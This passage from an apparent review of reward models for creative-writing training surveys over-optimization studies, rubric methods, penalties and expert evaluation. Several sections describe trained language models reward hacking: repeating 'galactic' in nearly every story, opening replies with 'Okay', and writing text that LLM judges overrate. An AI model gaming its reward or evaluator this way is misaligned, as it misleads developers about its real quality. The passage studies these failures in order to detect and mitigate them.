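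This is good evidence that WQRM can help select edits, but selection is a weaker test of a reward model than full training. Picking the best of 20 edits can make any kind of text at most 20 times as common. If a fault that WQRM overrates occurs in one edit in 10,000, it will appear in at most one chosen edit in 500. Full training has no such limit, because each adjustment makes the fault more common in the next batch, where the reward model can reward it again.

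The candidates in the trial were also unusually similar to WQRM's training data. The editing models had learned from LAMP, so they mostly made the kinds of changes WQRM had learned to judge. A model being trained with WQRM as its reward can write entirely new text and drift far from anything in LAMP. The trial therefore can't show whether WQRM's scores would still match writers' preferences after thousands of rounds of optimization.

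### What happens in full training

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, used LitBench's reward model, which learned from Reddit votes, to train Qwen3.5-35B to write stories. Training ran for 200 steps, with 512 stories per step. They tracked quality on EQ-Bench Creative Writing, a separate benchmark that uses an LLM judge.

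| Training | Best benchmark score | Benchmark score after 200 steps | Reward model's score late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| Reward model plus penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

When training used only the reward model, the reward score kept rising while the benchmark score fell from its peak. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the 1.26-point difference in the last column means that readers should prefer the stories from reward-only training 78% of the time, but the benchmark favoured the other stories. The benchmark scores come from an LLM judge, not experts, but a model that writes about galaxies for every prompt has an obvious problem.

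The penalties came from a second language model. Every five steps, it read 32 recent stories with their scores, looked for suspicious patterns in the stories that training was reinforcing, and described at most one new fault. An LLM judge then checked every story for the listed faults, and the program subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each one it found. A fault stayed on the list until no story showed it. Retraining the reward model on the faults the system had found didn't prevent over-optimization, so Baldo and colleagues favour correcting the reward during training.

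A judge's agreement with human or expert labels on existing texts may be a poor guide to how well it works when other models are trained against it. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale (2026) used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, in place of human judgment. They trained small Qwen3 judges to imitate its scores for answers to general instructions, then trained other models against those judges. For each judge, the table shows its agreement with gpt-oss-120b (Krippendorff's alpha) and how gpt-oss-120b rated the models trained against that judge at the end of training.

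| Judge | Agreement before training | Final score from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 0.897 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120b | 0.893 | High |
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.878 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning learned without copying | 0.860 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning copied from gpt-oss-120b | 0.859 | High |

The last two judges agreed with gpt-oss-120b almost equally well, but training with them led to opposite results. Larger judges without reasoning delayed over-optimization but didn't prevent it. The high scores were misleading because the trained models had learned to write text that gpt-oss-120b and other LLM judges, including GPT-4.1, overrate. A good score from a second LLM judge is therefore weak evidence that training has worked.

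Another approach is to stop training when over-optimization begins, get new expert feedback and update the evaluator. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tried this while training Qwen3-8B to write 1,000-word stories. Claude Opus 4.1 stood in for the expert, and another copy of Qwen3-8B did the routine scoring. Training directly on Opus's scores raised them by 39 points out of 100, but required on the order of 100,000 gradings. The table shows how much of that gain was achieved by methods that used fewer Opus gradings.

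| How the small judge learned from Opus | Share of the 39-point gain | Opus gradings needed |
|---|---|---|
| It didn't | 8% | Only enough to decide when to stop |
| Rubrics based on Opus's feedback | Up to 35% | 50 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on Opus's feedback | About 80% | Up to 20 times fewer |
| Fine-tuning on more feedback | 100% | 3 times fewer |

Without updates, over-optimization began within a few hundred steps. The first rubric update helped, but later ones barely did. Fine-tuning worked better, especially when the judge learned from Opus's written reasoning as well as its scores. These results are only about the procedure, since a human expert may be less consistent than Opus and object to different things.

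Ye and Benton had to cut short training on Opus's own scores because the stories eventually became too alike. An evaluator that reads one story at a time can't detect plots repeated across stories, so even a perfect judge of single stories would need a separate check on variety.

### Rubrics fitted to expert writing

Meta researchers announced another solution in September 2026 and published the details in October. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) removed one section, such as the introduction, from published computer-science papers and had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 write replacements of similar length. The same two models then preferred the AI section to the original 63.5% to 84.6% of the time, depending on which model wrote and which judged. The AI section always scored higher with rubrics that GPT-5.6 had written.

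The researchers count these as errors because they assume the published section is better. That assumption is plausible for papers chosen for their quality, but the researchers don't report having experts compare the originals with the replacements.

To correct the judges, Li and colleagues improved the instructions for writing rubrics, using 52 sections from 13 papers. They gave a language model cases where the current rubrics had scored AI sections above human ones, and had it revise the instructions to widen the gap in favour of the human text. On the five papers held back for testing, the human sections went from scoring 4.2 points below the AI sections to 2.76 points above them. The first rubrics were mostly lists of content to include, which favoured sections that summarized the whole paper, while the later ones gave credit for leaving out what belongs elsewhere.

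Any method that always labels the human text as better might only teach the judge to detect AI text. Li and colleagues have some evidence against this. They sorted human papers by writing quality and compared each group with GPT-5.6's sections. The human papers scored higher by 1.39 points in the best-written group, 0.95 in the middle group and 0.37 in the weakest. A judge that only detected AI text would have given all three groups about the same lead.

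They then trained Qwen3.5-27B against the rubrics. After each round they created a new set of rubrics aimed at the remaining faults. They trained on the first two sets and kept the third for testing. They scaled the scores so that the human originals always get 10.

| Writer | First set | Second set | Third set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, untrained | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| After one round of training | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
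| After two rounds | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 9.4 |

The first round raised the score on the rubrics used in training but sharply lowered it on the second set, another case of over-optimization. The second round fixed this. On the third set, the only one not used in training, the small model improved from 8.4 to 9.6 and matched Claude Opus 5.5. But the second set is a strange standard of expert writing, because eight of the study's ten AI writers score higher on it than the experts do.

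Training also raised Qwen's score for continuing stories from 2.8 to 8.2, but its score for Wikipedia sections rose only from 2.7 to 4.0. Li and colleagues partly blame the judge they used in training for the smaller gain. In a separate test, even with the improved rubrics, a weak judge still scored AI-written stories and Wikipedia sections above human-written ones, while stronger judges didn't.

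Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), a news report on the September announcement, quotes the researcher Jason Weston as saying "we've solved the AI slop problem". In 38 blind comparisons, the researchers preferred the trained model to the untrained one for 16 of 18 sections of their own papers and 19 of 20 stories. Results that one-sided are very unlikely to be chance. But the raters had developed the method and knew what it rewards, and they compared the trained model only with its untrained version. The results show that training improved a mid-sized model in its developers' judgment. To support the claim that slop is solved, outside experts would need to compare the model's writing with human originals.

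### Edits, votes or published originals

These studies use three sources of training pairs, and each has a weakness. Edited drafts have the clearest labels, because the two versions share their content and differ only where a professional chose to change something. But they are expensive, and they train a model to repair ordinary AI prose rather than to recognize an excellent story with an unusual structure.

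Votes are easy to collect and cover whole stories, but two stories on the same prompt differ in many ways, and a vote doesn't show which difference mattered. Published originals take no effort to label and can be excellent, but comparing them with AI text mixes differences in quality with differences in authorship.

A sensible approach would use published originals to find broad faults, such as sections that try to cover everything, and edits to teach the reward model to recognize smaller ones. Pairs of human texts that differ in quality would help check that the model isn't just detecting AI writing. Votes make sense when popularity is the goal.

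### One score or several

A single score is easy to optimize but doesn't show what is wrong with the writing. *POLARIS* (2026), a study of long stories, argues that trained reward models reduce quality to one number and go out of date as the writing changes. It instead uses an LLM judge that scores several dimensions and quotes evidence for each. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses three separate ModernBERT models to score whether a comment on a story addresses an important problem, is specific and suggests something the writer can do. Their scores correlated at least moderately with new human ratings, so the approach isn't limited to the original data.

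Training still requires combining several scores into one reward. If the scores are added, a model can make up for a dull plot with even more elaborate description. Li and colleagues avoided this in their evaluation by taking the lowest of the three rubric scores, so a strength under one set of rubrics couldn't offset a weakness under another. Neither adding the scores nor taking the lowest accounts for unmeasured qualities. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) warns that incomplete rubrics lead to reward hacking through those qualities.

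One blogger who drafts essays with an AI model had a similar experience on a small scale. An LLM judge picked the best of five rewrites of a paragraph, and the blogger thought its choice was worse than the original. In a blind comparison of human paragraphs with AI rewrites, the blogger preferred the human version 90% of the time, while the judge chose it 5% of the time. The blogger then replaced the judge with a program that counts typical AI phrases and a panel of LLM critics, each looking for one kind of flaw. After several rounds of revision, the results beat a single AI rewrite in a blind test on 40 paragraphs and did about as well as the human originals. This is only an anecdote, since the blogger was the sole rater and recognized some of the originals. The critics also almost always reported a flaw, as GPT-5 did when Shaib and colleagues asked it about one fault at a time.

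### One standard or many readers

Training a writing model to maximize a reward model's score can make it always use the style that a slight majority of readers prefer. Suppose 60% of readers prefer an ornate version of a story and 40% prefer a plain one. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry model scores the ornate version higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points, which correctly represents a modest preference. But a writing model trained to get the highest score will write the ornate version every time, so 40% of readers will get the version they like less.

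Jia, Song and colleagues (2025), in *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, found many conflicting preferences in 10,794 public judgments of creative and everyday answers. Some voters wanted detail and others wanted brevity. Voters picked a winner 79% of the time, but when two annotators reread 50 of the pairs of answers, they considered both answers acceptable in more than 92% of cases. Overall, the criteria that explained the winning answers looked no different from those that would have favoured the losing ones.

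Jia and colleagues therefore built reward models that read a statement of what the user wants before scoring. These models picked the matching answer 97% of the time, compared with 92% for GPT-4.1 given the same statements. Ordinary reward models, which didn't see the statements, matched the voters only 60% to 69% of the time on similar data. The comparison makes the new models look better than they are, because GPT-4o wrote each statement after reading both answers. A real user would have to describe their taste in advance, and in Lin and colleagues' study, experts' stated criteria predicted their scores poorly.

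A newspaper with a house style needs one standard and can train a reward model on its own editors' choices. A general writing assistant has users who want different things, so it needs a reward model that can adjust to their preferences, or at least several reward models that users can choose from.

### Countable features as reward, penalty or alarm

A linear feature model makes a poor reward, even if it predicts expert scores well. Each extra unit of a positively weighted feature raises the score by the same amount, so the highest-scoring text is always an extreme one. A model trained to maximize the score from Page's 1960s program would learn to write longer and longer essays.

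A reward can be based on how close a text's features are to those of human writing. The reward then falls if the text overshoots the human value, so a model can't keep gaining reward by pushing a feature further. Li and colleagues tried this for stories after noticing that training against rubrics had distorted the prose. They compared each story's features with those of the human original and multiplied the reward by the result.

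| Feature | Human | Untrained | Rubric reward | Rubric and feature reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per sentence | 17.1 | 13.4 | 27.1 | 19.7 |
| Paragraphs | 6.9 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| Semicolons per 100 words | 0.91 | 0.15 | 1.44 | 0.93 |
| Rubric score | 10.0 | 2.8 | 8.2 | 8.2 |

The rubric judge gave both trained versions an 8.2, so it apparently didn't penalize one of them for sentences nearly 60% longer than the human average. The feature reward moved all three features back towards human values without lowering the rubric score. But a model can match the human average sentence length with sentences that have no content, so a match doesn't show that the writing is good.

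Penalties need less justification, because they only have to identify what is clearly wrong in excess. Baldo and colleagues used penalties of this kind, although an LLM judge applied them. They point out that a pattern may be harmless once and become a problem only when it is everywhere. In a parallel experiment, they trained a model to counsel patients. With the reward model alone, the share of replies that started with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. With penalties, the share grew in the same way at first, but stopped growing once a penalty covered that opening.

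Linear features are probably safest to use as warning signs. A developer can track sentence length, repeated phrases and the most common unusual words during training without including them in the reward. If the share of stories containing "galactic" starts to climb, someone should read a sample. A feature is a more reliable warning when the model has had no reason to manipulate it, because a rewarded feature mostly shows how well the model has learned to satisfy it.

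### When to ask experts

Having experts score every draft would be too expensive. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid writers $100 to rank ten sets of three paragraphs, or $10 a set, and each set is about as long as a 1,000-word short story. At $10 a story, expert grading would cost $1 million for the 100,000 gradings in Ye and Benton's direct training, and $30,000 for the about 3,000 gradings in their rubric method.

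If the goal is to improve the evaluator, it may not be worth singling out the drafts it is least certain about to send to experts. Ye and Benton tried choosing stories on which the small judge's repeated scores varied most, or on which it disagreed most with Opus, and neither method worked better than choosing at random. Uncertainty is more useful when selecting texts for publication. WQRM's choices were barely better than chance when scores differed by half a point or less, so an editor could decide those cases and leave the clear ones to the model.

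Experts are also needed during training to detect when further optimization makes the writing worse. Ye and Benton checked about 100 stories at a time and stopped training when the expert's scores fell. They found over-optimization hard to reverse, so developers should save earlier versions of the model in case they need to return to one.

Experts need to read new work by the trained model, since any earlier agreement between them and the reward model was on different texts. Few studies have done this with people who weren't involved in the research. *Skill Training with Corruption and Reconstruction Loop* (2026) came close, though its method gives a model a library of learned writing skills rather than a reward model. Three people who work in short drama and two of the researchers compared scripts without knowing their source, and preferred those written with the library in 49 of 75 judgments.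 One professional screenwriter also preferred them to the human originals in 9 of 15 pairs, but with so few pairs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 80%.

A convincing test wouldn't have to be much larger. A developer needs about 200 independent comparisons, costing roughly $2,000 at the rate above, to have an 80% chance of detecting that experts prefer the new model 60% of the time. The experts should not have helped design the reward, and they should compare the trained model's writing with human writing and with the writing of earlier versions of the model. They should also read a batch of its stories in one sitting, because readers can't notice a repeated subject, such as galaxies, from a single story.
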